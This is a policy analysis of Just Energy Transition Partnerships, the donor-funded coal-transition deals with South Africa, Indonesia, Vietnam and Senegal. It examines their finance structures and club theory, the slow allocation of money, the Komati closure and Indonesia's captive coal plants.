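# Just Energy Transition Partnerships: climate finance from a club of donors, and its lessons for AI agreements

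## How a Just Energy Transition Partnership works

A Just Energy Transition Partnership (JETP) is a political agreement in which a group of rich governments offers one country finance to shift to cleaner energy while protecting workers and communities. South Africa signed the first in November 2021, during the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Indonesia and Vietnam followed in late 2022 and Senegal in June 2023, while talks with India failed. Most of the money on offer is loans. Some proposals for international agreements on AI risk involve a similar exchange, in which countries that do not build the most capable systems would accept rules in return for a share of the benefits.

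The donor governments behind each agreement call themselves the International Partners Group (IPG). Simpson, Jacobs and Gilmour (2023), in *Taking stock of Just Energy Transition Partnerships*, trace the donors' offer to the G7 summit of June 2021. According to the paper, Western governments wanted large coal-burning economies to move away from coal. They also wanted an alternative to China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure lending abroad, though they never said so openly. South Africa, where a think tank had already developed an early version of the scheme, insisted on the word "just".

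| Country | Signed | Headline sum | Donor group at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2 November 2021 | $8.5 billion | EU, France, Germany, UK, US |
| Indonesia | 15 November 2022 | $20 billion, half of it private | Canada, Denmark, EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Norway, UK, US |
| Vietnam | 14 December 2022 | $15.5 billion, half of it private | The same ten as for Indonesia |
| Senegal | 22 June 2023 | €2.5 billion (about $2.7 billion) | Canada, EU, France, Germany, UK |

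The four sums add up to almost $47 billion. In each case the donors gave themselves three to five years to "mobilise" the money, which includes persuading others to lend as well as lending it themselves. Senegal burns little coal, so its agreement is instead about adding renewable power, which is meant to reach 40% of installed capacity by 2030, according to the UK government's *Senegal and the International Partners Group announce Just Energy Transition Partnership* (2023).

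Membership has since changed. *The Just Energy Transition Partnership Crossroads* (Csanadi and Helmeci, 2025) reports that Denmark and the Netherlands later joined South Africa's group, while Canada, Spain and Switzerland pledged money without joining. With further sums from development banks, pledges to South Africa had reached about $12.8 billion by early 2025. In March 2025, the United States rescinded its commitments to South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam. Germany replaced it as co-leader of Indonesia's group, alongside Japan.

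### From declaration to payment

A JETP begins with a political declaration, which heads of government usually announce at a summit. At that point donors intend to provide the headline sum, but only if certain conditions are met. The declaration in the European Commission's *France, Germany, UK, US and EU launch ground-breaking International Just Energy Transition* (2021) makes South Africa's $8.5 billion subject to agreement on an investment framework, how South Africa may use the funds and the terms of the finance. A week before the signing, EU governments were still working from a draft, the Council of the European Union's *Just Energy Transition Partnership in support of the Just Transition* (2021), which left the sum blank, possibly because it was confidential. The draft also listed tasks for the first six months, including outlining the terms of financing, but the signed version has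 no such list.

Within days of the signing, South Africa's environment minister wrote in *Just transition pledge a step in the right direction for developing nations* (Creecy, 2021) that a finance team would "unpack the details of the offer" and that its work would determine whether the offer was in the national interest.

Neither side can enforce the agreement. The Indonesian agreement, the Biden administration's *Joint Statement on the Launch of the Just Energy Transition Partnership* (2022), states that it is not a binding international agreement. The Vietnamese one, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Political Declaration on establishing the Just Energy Transition Partnership with Viet Nam*, adds that it creates no rights or obligations under international law.

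The next step is a secretariat, a small office that coordinates ministries, donors and banks. Indonesia's opened in February 2023, three months after the signing, and Simpson and colleagues note that the governments expected it to produce a full plan within six months. The Vietnamese government and the donors were to direct Vietnam's secretariat jointly. South Africa and its partners set up a task force.

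The recipient government then writes an investment plan, which lists projects and estimates their cost. South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam each took about a year. Senegal promised a plan within twelve months, but Csanadi and Helmeci found that it had not released one by October 2025. Donors also have a say in the plan. They endorsed South Africa's in the European Commission's *Joint Statement* (2022). Indonesia's money depends on their agreement to its plan, and Vietnam's government "fully" leads the drafting but has to present the plan to them for endorsement.

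The plans also showed that the packages were small compared with the funding needed. South Africa's and Indonesia's plans each call for close to $100 billion. Csanadi and Helmeci calculate that the headline packages cover about 13% of the need in South Africa, 20% in Indonesia and 33% in Vietnam. Their estimate of Vietnam's need includes only the aid and foreign investment that the energy sector requires.

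After the plan, the government has to negotiate for the money one lender at a time. The IPG does not offer a syndicated loan, in which several lenders sign a single contract with common terms and the borrower deals with one agent. Hauber (2023), in *Financing the JETP*, counted more than 50 separate packages for Indonesia, from $700,000 to $1.7 billion, and more than 40 for Vietnam, each with its own qualification process and operating requirements. Even a single donor may work through several institutions. Germany offers South Africa grants through its technical cooperation agency, GIZ, and concessional loans through its development bank, KfW. The United States had four bodies involved before it left.

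Officials in Jakarta and Hanoi therefore have to match each project to a funding package. A ministry that wants a transmission line has to find a package whose rules allow one, pass that lender's checks, and start again with another lender if the money falls short. By Hauber's count, donors had attached preconditions or particular projects to 55% of the Indonesian funds and almost 20% of the Vietnamese funds, and they had chosen most of those projects before the national plans existed. Some projects had been under discussion before the JETPs were created, so part of the headline sum was not new money.

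Jain and Bustami (2025), in *Realizing the Potential of Just Energy Transition Partnerships*, blame the rush to announce deals at summits for much of the later delay. That is fair, but Simpson and colleagues reasonably argue that without the pressure of a public agreement between leaders, the governments would almost certainly not have produced their plans so quickly. They think the work will realistically take ten to twenty years.

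When a lender and a borrower agree on a project, the lender's board or ministry approves it, the two sides sign a contract, and the lender pays, usually in instalments as the work advances. Money is pledged when a donor promises it, allocated when the donor assigns it to a programme, approved when the lender clears it, and disbursed when it leaves the lender's account. These amounts can differ greatly, so a headline that quotes an allocation can badly mislead readers about how much has been paid. Jain and Bustami report that the World Bank had allocated $497 million to the closure of Komati, a South African coal plant, but had disbursed only $1 million of it by early 2025.

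### What the money consists of

Grants, which the recipient never repays, make up less than 5% of the donors' offer to South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam, according to Csanadi and Helmeci. That is low even for these donors. The EU and its member states gave 41% of their public climate finance as grants in 2025, according to the European Commission's *EU finance for climate action*.

A concessional loan has to be repaid in full, but on easier terms than the borrower could get in the market: a lower interest rate, more years to repay, or a longer wait before repayments start. Such loans make up about half of South Africa's package. They make up about 60% of the public part of Indonesia's package and a third of the public part of Vietnam's. The easier a loan's terms are compared with the market's, the larger the gift it contains, so two concessional loans of the same size can be worth very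 different amounts. A commercial loan has market terms and contains no gift, though it can still help a borrower that private banks would refuse.

A guarantee is a promise to cover a lender's loss if the borrower fails to pay. Its full amount counts towards the headline sum, even if the guarantor never has to pay anything. Britain and the United States offered the World Bank up to $2 billion in guarantees for Indonesia, a fifth of the public half of that package. With this backing, the Bank could lend Indonesia more than its normal limit, and Indonesia would have to repay the Bank. Hauber argues that the same $2 billion could support $8 billion or more of projects if it covered specific risks that deter private investors. He adds that the Bank has preferred to lend directly to governments.

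An export credit is a loan or guarantee with which a government helps foreign buyers pay for goods from its own companies. According to Csanadi and Helmeci, export credits make up $1.89 billion of Spain's pledge to South Africa, or over 80% of the total. Jain and Bustami, however, list nearly all of the pledge as concessional loans. Both descriptions may be defensible, since an export credit can have concessional terms, but the second leaves out that the money is meant to help sell Spanish goods.

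With a policy-based loan, the lender pays into the government's general budget after the government carries out agreed reforms, so the loan does not directly fund construction. Hauber found that more than 55% of the public money for Indonesia was set to go to such loans or to ordinary loans to state-owned bodies, which he calls business as usual for development aid.

The last component is private co-investment. The Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ), a group of banks and investors, was to raise half of the Indonesian and Vietnamese packages. Its members promised only to "work to mobilise and facilitate" the money, and only if public finance arrived first. This approach relies on "blended finance", in which grants and cheap public loans absorb enough of a project's cost or risk to attract commercial banks. But Csanadi and Helmeci point out that some of the public money also depends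 on private commitments, so where both conditions apply, public and private lenders can each wait for the other.

Matching every public dollar with a private one was an ambitious target. In 2025 the EU and its members mobilised €9.3 billion of private climate finance alongside €32.3 billion of public money, or about 29 private cents per public euro. The comparison is rough, because much of that public money went to adaptation projects that offer investors little profit, but it suggests that the GFANZ half of the two packages was the least certain part from the start.

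### Why coal plants are hard to close early

Daley and Lawrie (2026) point out in *The broken promise of coal transition finance* that the Indonesian programme had not shut any power plants by June 2026. Politics explains much of this, but the economics would be difficult under any government.

Before building a coal plant, a private company normally signs a power purchase agreement, under which the grid company buys the plant's electricity for decades. The terms are often "take-or-pay", meaning the grid company pays for the agreed output whether or not it needs the electricity. Banks rely on this contract when they lend for construction. If the grid company later buys solar power instead, it still pays for the coal power it no longer uses. To end the contract early, it must compensate the owners, who in turn must repay the banks. If the owners are foreign, the government may also face a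 legal claim from abroad.

A plant's age greatly affects how much its remaining income is worth. Suppose a plant earns its owners $100 million a year after running costs, and they discount future income at 8% a year. The remaining income is worth about $1.07 billion today if the contract has 25 years left, and about $400 million if it has five. South Africa's coal plants are about forty years old on average and Indonesia's are closer to ten, which is one reason donors started with South Africa.

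The same arithmetic gives a fund with little money an unfortunate incentive to pay for distant closures. If the owners of the 25-year plant agree to shut it ten years early, in year 15, the income they give up is worth only about $210 million today. That amount is low because the lost income is at least 15 years away, but so is the cut in emissions.

The costs include replacing the electricity as well as compensation. Wind and solar plants need transmission lines and storage to supply power day and night as a coal plant does. A government that closes coal plants before the replacement works risks blackouts and angry voters. In Indonesia, many coal plants are "captive", meaning they supply a single industrial site such as a nickel smelter. Csanadi and Helmeci explain that these sites often lack a reliable grid connection, so the smelter has no other source of power to switch to.

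Moving away from coal also puts jobs at risk. South Africa alone has more than 90,000 coal miners, and Simpson and colleagues report the government's view that the transition could win popular support only if the programme looked after them and their communities. Retraining, pensions and support for mining towns earn no revenue to repay a loan, so they need grants, which are the smallest part of the packages.

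### In what sense a JETP is a club

Hauber calls the donors a "club of industrialized countries", and "club" is also a term in economics. In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), James Buchanan analysed goods that a group can share while keeping others out, such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers everyone's share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. The club reaches its best size when the crowding added by another member would just outweigh the saving.

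William Nordhaus applied the idea to climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). A stable climate benefits every country, including those that don't cut emissions, so each has a reason to leave the cuts to others. Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on imports from all countries outside it. In his model, voluntary coalitions without penalties achieved very little, while even small tariffs made it worthwhile for many countries to join and stay.

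Political scientists use "minilateral" for cooperation among a few states, as opposed to the nearly 200 parties to the UN climate convention. In *A Minilateral Solution for Global Climate Change?* (2016), Robert Falkner examined three arguments for such groups: they bargain more efficiently, can reserve benefits for members, and give powerful states a forum that reflects their power. He thought such groups could help negotiations but doubted they would remove the deeper obstacles to an ambitious global agreement.

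A JETP is a minilateral club in which a few donors decide whether to take part and which countries to approach. According to Zero Carbon Analytics' *Indonesia’s just energy transition partnership*, the G7 announced in June 2022 that it was "working towards" partnerships with India, Indonesia, Senegal and Vietnam. No wider body voted on that list. By contrast, developing countries hold half the board seats at the Green Climate Fund, which serves the UN climate convention. Shafiqul Alam, an energy finance analyst in Bangladesh, told Energy Monitor that JETPs have been accused of unfairly putting middle-income countries ahead of poorer ones.

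The group's small size sped up the initial agreement, and South Africa's declaration came less than five months after the 2021 G7 summit. It helped much less afterwards, when each donor negotiated separately. Adding a donor creates an unusual form of Buchanan's crowding problem, because the burden falls mainly on the recipient, whose officials have another set of rules to satisfy.

A JETP is hardly a club in Nordhaus's sense. Recipients do not join the IPG, so Indonesia has no vote on what the donors offer Vietnam. Signing also brings Indonesia no trade privileges, and countries outside the arrangement pay no tariff for staying out. The EU's carbon border levy, which charges importers of certain goods for the emissions from making them, comes closer to Nordhaus's design, but it applies to South African steel whether or not South Africa has a JETP. Donors can also leave freely, and the agreements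 gave the remaining members no means of penalising the United States when it left.

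## South Africa: the first agreement and the slow exit from coal

### Meridian's proposal

Meridian Economics, a small think tank in Cape Town, developed the early version of South Africa's agreement. By its own account, Tyler and Mgoduso's *Just energy transitions and partnerships in Africa* (2022), it began about three years before the Glasgow announcement. It did technical work and tried to persuade officials in South Africa and abroad that such a deal was possible. President Cyril Ramaphosa presented the idea at a UN climate summit in September 2019.

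Meridian called its plan the Just Transition Transaction. Eskom, the state power company, had a related plan called the "Just Energy Transition Transaction", a name Csanadi and Helmeci mistakenly give to Meridian's plan. Polity's *The Just Energy Transition Transaction in South Africa* (2022) describes how Meridian's concept developed independently inside Eskom. By 2021 Eskom mainly wanted money for green infrastructure, starting at Komati, while Meridian also wanted to deal with Eskom's debt. Eskom owed more than R400 billion (about $27 billion) and could not service the debt without help from the Treasury.

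*Climate finance to transform energy infrastructure as part of a just transition* (Winkler, Keen and Marquard, 2020) describes the basic exchange. Foreign lenders would provide low-interest loans, South Africa would close coal plants sooner than planned, and part of the money would go into a fund for the workers and towns hurt by the closures.

Meridian published detailed terms shortly before the Glasgow conference, which Engineering News reported in *‘Just Transition Transaction’ can unlock fiscal space for South Africa’s low-carbon shift*. South Africa would borrow $16 billion over 25 years at the market rate, which was then about 5.5%. Each year, its interest bill would fall by $7 for every tonne of carbon dioxide it had avoided, measured against its official 2019 electricity plan. Meridian calculated that this would cut the effective interest rate to about 1.5%.

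In a year when the whole $16 billion is outstanding, interest at 5.5% would come to $880 million. If South Africa avoided 50 million tonnes of emissions, it would owe $350 million less, an effective rate of about 3.3%. To reach 1.5%, it would have to avoid about 91 million tonnes, which is a lot for a country that aims to emit no more than 420 million tonnes in 2030. If it avoided nothing, it would pay the market rate, so lenders would pay only for results and the government could decide how fast to cut emissions.

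The Treasury already planned to borrow dollars abroad, and the new loan would replace some of that borrowing, so Meridian's managing director, Grové Steyn, could argue that the deal would reduce the country's debt burden. The money would help recapitalise the three companies that were to succeed Eskom, and would pay for a Just Transition Fund in Mpumalanga, the eastern province where most of the coal mines and coal plants are. TechCentral reported that Meridian wanted one facility for all of it, run by an existing multilateral climate fund and guaranteed by rich countries.

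The agreement kept little of this design. The $8.5 billion that South Africa accepted in November 2021 was about half of what Meridian had proposed. Lenders set their own terms, with no general discount for tonnes avoided, and each donor used its own institutions. The agreement also lacked the proposed fund for workers. In 2023 the Presidential Climate Commission, which advises the president and includes government, business, union and community representatives, was still consulting on how to set up a financing mechanism for that purpose, according to Mining Weekly's *Presidency says progress being made to increase grant funding*.

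The donors' original offer consisted of 63% concessional loans, 18% commercial loans, 15% guarantees and 4% grants. These figures come from *JETPs just transition finance blueprints or business as usual* (2022), a briefing by the research institute Trade and Industrial Policy Strategies (TIPS). The grants came to $330 million, of which Germany offered $198 million and France $2.5 million. Between 2016 and 2020 the same five donors had given South Africa $3.7 billion in grants for health, education and other purposes, so the new grants were small even by the donors' own standards. TIPS put the cost of a just transition in the Mpumalanga coalfields alone at R60 billion, roughly ten times the grants on offer.

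Meridian later suggested that grants and concessional finance should make up at least a third of the total. The donors easily met that test if the total is the $8.5 billion package, since two-thirds of it was labelled as one or the other. They fell far short if the total is the roughly $98 billion that South Africa later said it needed, a third of which would be about $33 billion. The larger total fits Meridian's purpose better, because the cheap money was supposed to draw in the rest.

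Meridian's plan was also mostly a loan, so the bigger loss was its link between the interest rate and emissions. By the time the first investment plan was due, Emily Tyler of Meridian wanted more grants. *Just Energy Transition Partnerships* (Torres Gunfaus, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) argued that the finance should be largely concessional and grant-based, and that debt relief might be the most important climate measure of all. It also criticised South Africa for not being open enough about how it worked out its financial needs.

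### The Investment Plan and the Implementation Plan

*South Africa's Just Energy Transition Investment Plan*, which the government published in November 2022, estimates that the country needs about R1.5 trillion for 2023 to 2027. Nearly half, R711 billion, is for electricity: new wind and solar plants, transmission lines and the closure of coal stations. Municipal services and green hydrogen, which is made with renewable power, account for about R319 billion each. Another R128 billion is for electric vehicles and R2.7 billion is for skills.

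The Implementation Plan followed a year later and added two areas, energy efficiency and moving freight from road to rail. The government has since assigned a lead department or agency to each part of the work. For example, the Industrial Development Corporation, a state lender, runs the hydrogen and vehicle programmes, and the higher education department runs the work on skills.

Both plans support the country's 2030 emissions target of 350 to 420 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The previous target was 398 to 614 million tonnes, a range so wide that South Africa could have met it while doing very little. The government tightened the range in 2021, shortly before it signed the JETP.

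Much of the plan has little to do with closing coal plants. Mudau (2026), a policy adviser at the climate think tank E3G, sees this as a strength because South Africans wrote the plan around their own priorities, which made the partnership more responsive to them. The drawback is that a small package has to cover hydrogen, cars, ports and city grids as well as power stations. Skills account for about $180 million of the estimated need, or less than 0.2%. The Commission says the country needs at least $10 billion over three decades for what it calls climate justice outcomes.

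### Komati

Komati is the only coal station that South Africa has closed since signing, and it is a poor example of a climate deal closing a plant early. The station was more than fifty years old. According to the Presidential Climate Commission's *Komati Power Station Recommendations Report* (2023), Eskom took its nine generating units out of service one by one between 2018 and 2022. Daily Investor reported the Commission's view that Eskom would have had to close the station anyway because it was reaching the end of its working life. A speaker at a panel covered by the Mail & Guardian in November 2025 also said that the idea of a renewable energy transition arrived only "at the tail end" of the closure.

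Komati is a better test of whether donors can help a town when its power station shuts. The station's last unit stopped in October 2022, and the World Bank approved a $497 million project there the following month. The project was supposed to show what a "just" transition meant. It would pay for dismantling the station, building solar, wind and battery plants on the site, and creating work for people nearby. The World Bank's *What is the Eskom Just Energy Transition Project?* (2023) lists a $439.5 million loan from the Bank, a $47.5 million concessional loan from a Canadian fund and a $10 million grant, which was 2% of the total.

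The World Bank (2022) promised that Eskom's workers could transfer to other stations or retrain for the renewable plants. A transfer protects the employee, but the town may lose their wages. For everyone else, the Bank planned training, support for small businesses and community projects in farming, manufacturing and digital technology. It expected about 15,000 people to benefit, though many of them would not get a job.

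Very little of this was in place when the station closed. *How South Africa botched its first coal power-plant transition*, a 2023 article on the Commission's findings, reported that there had been little attempt to consult workers or create new jobs. Ministers had made matters worse by misleadingly claiming that the station could have stayed open. Workers and residents told the Commission that officials had consulted them after the fact and that the closure was a "fait accompli", which Eskom conceded.

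The replacement was slow as well. In June 2025, more than two and a half years after the closure, Eskom was still hoping to award contracts that year for 72 megawatts of solar power and 150 megawatts of batteries, according to Polity's *Eskom reports progress on 5 GW repowering pipeline* (2025). The World Bank had hoped the site would become a blueprint, but by early 2025 it had paid out almost none of its money for the project. In February 2026, Ramaphosa said that the closure had left many residents unemployed and the community "without a clear recovery pathway", and he asked the Commission to make Komati a priority, according to Polity's *Just transition an environmental, economic, social imperative, PCC says* (2026).

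Eskom has learned some of the lessons. Its chief executive, Dan Marokane, said in 2025 that the company was preparing more at other stations before shutting any down. It plans solar plants and batteries at Arnot, Camden, Hendrina and Kriel, with wind at Arnot and 1,000 megawatts of gas at Kriel. At Grootvlei, a Dutch-funded greenhouse and training centre for farm workers is under construction while the station is still open.

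The World Bank is considering lending a further $140 million to build renewable plants at five stations, towards a total cost of $2.5 billion. *Repowering Energy Systems for Energy Transition PforR Program*, a page on the Early Warning System, which tracks development bank projects, lists a vote for February 2027. The plan is sensible, but it makes the next closures depend on construction that has barely begun. People who oppose a closure can also now cite the town of Komati as a real example.

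### Power cuts and postponed closures

South Africa has had scheduled power cuts since 2007. When Eskom can't meet demand, it switches off one area after another so that the whole grid does not fail, a practice it calls "load-shedding". The cuts were worst from 2021 to 2023, while the government was signing the JETP and writing its plans. The South African Reserve Bank estimated that the cuts reduced annual economic growth by between 0.7 and 3.2 percentage points. Many observers also blame them for the African National Congress's loss of its majority in the 2024 election, the first time this had happened since apartheid ended.

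In these conditions it was very hard to argue for closing a power station, because even an old, unreliable plant supplies some electricity. Under the 2019 electricity plan, more than 11,000 megawatts of coal capacity was expected to retire by 2030. Oxpeckers' *Locked into coal* (2026) reports that Eskom postponed several of the closures because of the risk to supply. By April 2026, only Komati had closed, and 14 coal stations with nearly 38,000 megawatts of capacity were supplying the grid.

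Power cuts can't fully explain why the closures stopped, because the closures did not resume after the cuts began to ease in early 2024. The coal industry had opposed closure before the cuts were at their worst. ECDPM's *Two years into South Africa’s Just Energy Transition Partnership* describes a fight inside the governing alliance between coal interests, who wanted to keep the plants running longer, and reformers, who wanted cheaper renewable power. Ramaphosa backed the reformers when he authorised talks with the donors, but he kept opponents of reform in his cabinet.

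The best known of these is Gwede Mantashe, the minister for minerals and petroleum. In mid-2023 he called the just energy transition a foreign concept and said that South Africa could not work from a programme drawn up by the developed North. He was wrong about the history, since South Africa's largest union federation had long called for a just transition and the financial idea came from Cape Town. His complaint about who sets the pace is harder to dismiss, because the lenders decide when and on what terms they pay. SAnews' *Just Energy Transition must balance economic priorities and decarbonisation* (2026) reports that he repeated this complaint in a July 2026 speech, objecting to developed nations prescribing "the pace and scale of transition".

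In August 2026, South Africa's electricity minister, Kgosientsho Ramokgopa, said the country's exit from coal would not follow foreign agendas (Ncube, 2026). Coal still supplied about 83% of the country's electricity at the time.

The largest item in the Investment Plan was supposed to help with these closures. It comes through the Climate Investment Funds, which comprises two funds at the World Bank. In 2022 the Climate Investment Funds set up a programme to retire coal plants early in six countries, and South Africa's share is $2.6 billion. Because the closures were being delayed, the government had to submit an updated plan for the money.

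The funds' governing committee then delayed its decision because the United States objected. The United States was involved in the funds as well as in the JETP, because the Biden administration had lent $950 million to one of the two funds in 2022. The committee approved the plan in June 2025, about four months after the United States had left the partnership. A donor can evidently leave a JETP and still delay part of the money. In December 2025 officials were still settling which activities the $2.6 billion would pay for.

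### Who has allocated what

Pledges to South Africa kept growing during 2025. The UK government's *12-month Just Energy Transition Partnership leaders’ update 2025* (2025) counts $10 billion from the International Partners Group. Pledges from other governments bring the total to $12.4 billion, and those from development banks bring it to $13.7 billion. The update's annex, the International Partners Group's *IPG Spending Progress Update* (2025), reports that about $3.8 billion had been allocated by 3 December 2025. Bloomberg's *UK Extends $1 Billion Climate-Pact Guarantee to South Africa* (2026) described the same amount as "deployed", which makes it sound as if the money had been spent.

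By May 2026, about $5.8 billion of nearly $14 billion (41%) had been allocated, according to *Unprepared projects hold back climate finance* (Molelekwa, 2026), an article for the investigative outlet Oxpeckers, which has tracked the money since 2023. The figures vary greatly by donor.

| Source of finance | Pledged | Allocated by May 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $2.68 billion | $2.68 billion | 100% |
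| World Bank | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| France | $1.08 billion (possibly $1.8 billion) | $760 million | 70% (or 42%) |
| United Kingdom | $1.83 billion | $347 million | 19% |
| Climate Investment Funds coal programme | $2.6 billion | $50 million | 2% |
| Spain | $2.28 billion | $3 million | 0.1% |

Molelekwa says France has allocated 42% of a $1.08 billion pledge, but the $760 million allocated is 70% of that amount. The pledge figure is most likely a misprint for $1.8 billion, which would make the share 42%, and the allocation is substantial either way.

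The $2 billion increase in five months was also probably less impressive than it looks. The December figure comes from an update on the donor governments' own spending, while the May figure includes the World Bank's $1 billion, so part of the rise may come from counting more lenders. Mudau gives a slightly higher and apparently later figure, $6.12 billion of more than $14 billion.

Germany and the World Bank account for almost two-thirds of the money allocated by May 2026. The World Bank's whole contribution is a policy-based loan, which needs no building site or contractor, so the Bank could allocate $1 billion with a single agreement. Germany has also made policy-based loans, but its money also covers hydrogen, skills and city infrastructure. Spain's export credits, by contrast, are useful only when a South African buyer wants Spanish equipment. The coal programme, the part closest to the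 agreement's purpose, had allocated 2% by the same date.

Grants have moved faster than loans. The donors raised the grants in their offer from $330 million to $713 million by October 2023, according to the UK government's *South Africa’s Just Energy Transition is progressing* (2023). South Africa's Presidency publishes a register that names each grant, its purpose and its recipient. By mid-2024 it listed $821 million in pledged grants, of which $613 million (75%) had been allocated, according to Engineering News' *$613m in JET-IP grants allocated to projects, Presidency reports*. This suggests that money is easier to allocate when it doesn't have to be repaid. The pledged grants made up only about 7% of the $11.7 billion then on offer, up from 4% of the original offer.

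The donors' list of projects shows how some of the allocated money is used. Germany's KfW lent Cape Town €150 million to strengthen its grid and agreed a €200 million credit line with the Development Bank of Southern Africa, a state-owned lender. The European Investment Bank is lending €350 million to Transnet, the state freight company, for railways, ports and pipelines. Britain's development finance institution and a British-backed guarantee company provided $100 million in guarantees for an electricity trader, so that new wind and solar plants can count on being paid. The Netherlands gave a €27.5 million grant for a plant in Johannesburg that turns waste into electricity.

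The projects for people in the coal belt are far smaller. Britain is putting £2 million into a scheme that encourages banks to lend to farms in Mpumalanga. Denmark helped train 20 teachers there. The EU, Germany and Switzerland are together providing €32.7 million for technical colleges and skills, the largest of these projects, but less than a tenth of the loan to Transnet.

### Too few projects or the wrong kind of money

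Officials in the Presidency's project unit, which coordinates the programme, say the main problem is a lack of projects ready for finance. "We don't have a shortage of capital in South Africa," its financing manager, Neil Cole, told Molelekwa. He said there are plenty of ideas, but few have the business plans, permits and cost estimates that lenders require. His unit has raised money to help communities prepare proposals and runs a platform that matches projects with grants.

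This problem is serious for municipalities, which distribute much of the country's electricity. Many owe Eskom large sums because they collect too little from their customers or lose power through failing equipment. Cole says many have effectively become unbankable. Even if a loan were well priced, a lender would still have to ask how such a town could repay it.

The government's answer is the Municipal Utility Reform Programme, which began in November 2025 with four municipalities in Mpumalanga: Lekwa, Mbombela, Govan Mbeki and Emalahleni. The National Treasury will borrow the money and pass it through the Development Bank of Southern Africa, which will hire the developers and contractors. The municipalities get better water and power networks without having to persuade a lender that they are creditworthy. The plan relies on a $400 million loan from the African Development Bank, backed by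 a $1 billion British guarantee. The guarantee was due to expire at the end of 2025, and the loan would have been in jeopardy if Britain and the African Development Bank had not extended it. The programme gets around weak municipal finances, but it moves the risk to the Treasury and ultimately to taxpayers.

Critics think the money is slow partly because its terms don't suit the work. The Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ) in Johannesburg argued in a brief on the original offer that "de-risking", in which the state takes on risks to attract private investors, worsens public finances by exposing the state to more debt. The Blended Finance Taskforce's *Making Climate Capital Work* objected that donors were counting money they had already committed, which it called "greenwashing". The general secretary of the Climate Justice Coalition, a group of more than 60 unions and community organisations,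 complained in The Conversation's *South Africa pioneered plans to transition to renewable energy* that the model seemed to favour foreign capital. He also blamed his own government, tracing many of the faults to decades of poor investment before the deal.

Both sides can find support in the donor figures. The critics can point out that grants were allocated quickly while export credits and guarantees went unused. Cole can reply that the largest loans also moved quickly, because they were policy-based and needed no prepared project. The figures don't settle the argument, because donors that offered different kinds of money also differed in whether that money needed a prepared project.

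The two explanations also overlap more than their advocates admit, because whether a project is "ready" depends on the finance on offer. A retraining scheme for miners may have a full plan and a budget, but without revenue it will never be ready for a loan. A bankrupt municipality is in a similar position. Cole is probably right about transmission lines and solar farms, which have revenue but lack preparation. More preparation would therefore help South Africa spend the loans, but it would do much less for the coal towns.

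Four and a half years after the signing, Ntombifuthi Tshabalala, an economist at TIPS, told Molelekwa that the country was still in the "very, very early stages of implementation". The donors had said they would mobilise the money over three to five years, and that period was nearly over. Tshabalala warned that delay itself does harm, because nobody wants to invest in a town whose future is unclear.

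### Reforms and the emissions target

The donors' case for the partnership now rests more on reform than on closures. Their December 2025 update credits it with helping to improve conditions for the transition, free up finance and maintain political momentum. The main reform is to the electricity market. A law in force since January 2025 allows for competition, and Eskom has been moving its transmission business into a separate company. In November 2025 the regulator approved a licence for that company to run a wholesale market, where generators will compete to sell power. The government set April 2026 as the launch date.

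South Africa also needs more than 14,000 kilometres of new transmission lines over ten years, and in July 2025 it invited private companies to qualify for the first 1,164 kilometres. A new guarantee company backed by the World Bank is supposed to reassure investors that they will be paid. Eskom has recovered somewhat, and in September 2025 it announced its first annual profit since 2017.

It is hard to say how much of this the JETP caused. German experts helped the transmission company prepare for its role as market operator, Danish officials advised on regulation, and the policy-based loans supported the reforms. But South Africa had strong reasons of its own to change a system that could not meet demand for electricity, and Mudau, who is broadly sympathetic to the partnership, says that domestic policy drove the reforms. The donors seem to have made them easier and perhaps faster.

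The donors say in their update that it is "now clear" that South Africa will miss the ambitious end of its 2030 emissions target, 350 million tonnes. They still see a credible way to stay within the target range if the country speeds up, and both the Commission and the environment department have expressed confidence that it will meet the range's upper limit of 420 million tonnes. In October 2025 the government set a range of 320 to 380 million tonnes for 2035, higher than the Commission had recommended. Its new electricity plan, approved the same month, includes more than 17,000 megawatts of wind and solar power by 2030, but also 6,000 megawatts of gas.

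South Africa's project unit was to begin evaluating the programme with the donors in 2026. Germany is paying about €10 million for a related project, described in the International Climate Initiative's *Accelerating implementation of South Africa’s Just Energy Transition Investment Plan (JET IP)*, that includes a series of evaluations up to the end of 2028 and a national register of investments. The existing register of grants records where the money was assigned, and the new one is also meant to track whether the money leads to fair outcomes for workers and communities.

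## Indonesia: a $20 billion pledge and the coal plant that stayed open

Indonesia's agreement came a year after South Africa's and was more than twice as large. In the joint statement of November 2022, the donor governments pledged to mobilise $10 billion over three to five years. Banks in the GFANZ alliance would work to raise at least $10 billion more, starting with a group of seven that included Bank of America, HSBC and Japan's MUFG.

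In return, Indonesia accepted targets for its power sector, conditional on international support. Emissions would peak by 2030 at no more than 290 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about a fifth below the 357 million tonnes the parties otherwise expected. Renewables would supply at least 34% of electricity by 2030. The sector would reach net zero by 2050, ten years ahead of the country's goal for the whole economy. These targets covered every power plant in the country, including captive plants at smelters and other industrial sites.

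The terms for new coal plants were looser. Indonesia would freeze its list of planned coal plants for the public grid, but for captive plants it only had to follow restrictions it had already adopted and look for clean alternatives. An alternative counted only if it cost no more than coal, could run around the clock and took no longer to build. A company that wanted a coal plant for its smelter could easily argue that nothing met all these tests.

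### Why the plan left out the smelters' coal plants

A year later, JETP Indonesia's *Comprehensive Investment and Policy Plan* (2023) replaced the nationwide targets for 2030 with new ones for the public grid alone: emissions of no more than 250 million tonnes and a renewable share of 44%. It kept the 2050 date for net zero but applied that only to the grid as well.

Both new numbers look tougher than the old ones, but they cover only the grid and leave out captive coal plants. Suppose the grid produces 100 units of electricity, 44 of them renewable, and captive coal plants produce another 30. The renewable share of all electricity is then 44 out of 130, or 34%, the same as the original target. Climate Action Tracker's *Policies & action* (2023) estimated that the power sector's total emissions could reach almost 400 million tonnes in 2030 even if the grid emitted only 250 million. That total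 is well above the original limit, and also above the 357 million tonnes that the parties had expected without an agreement.

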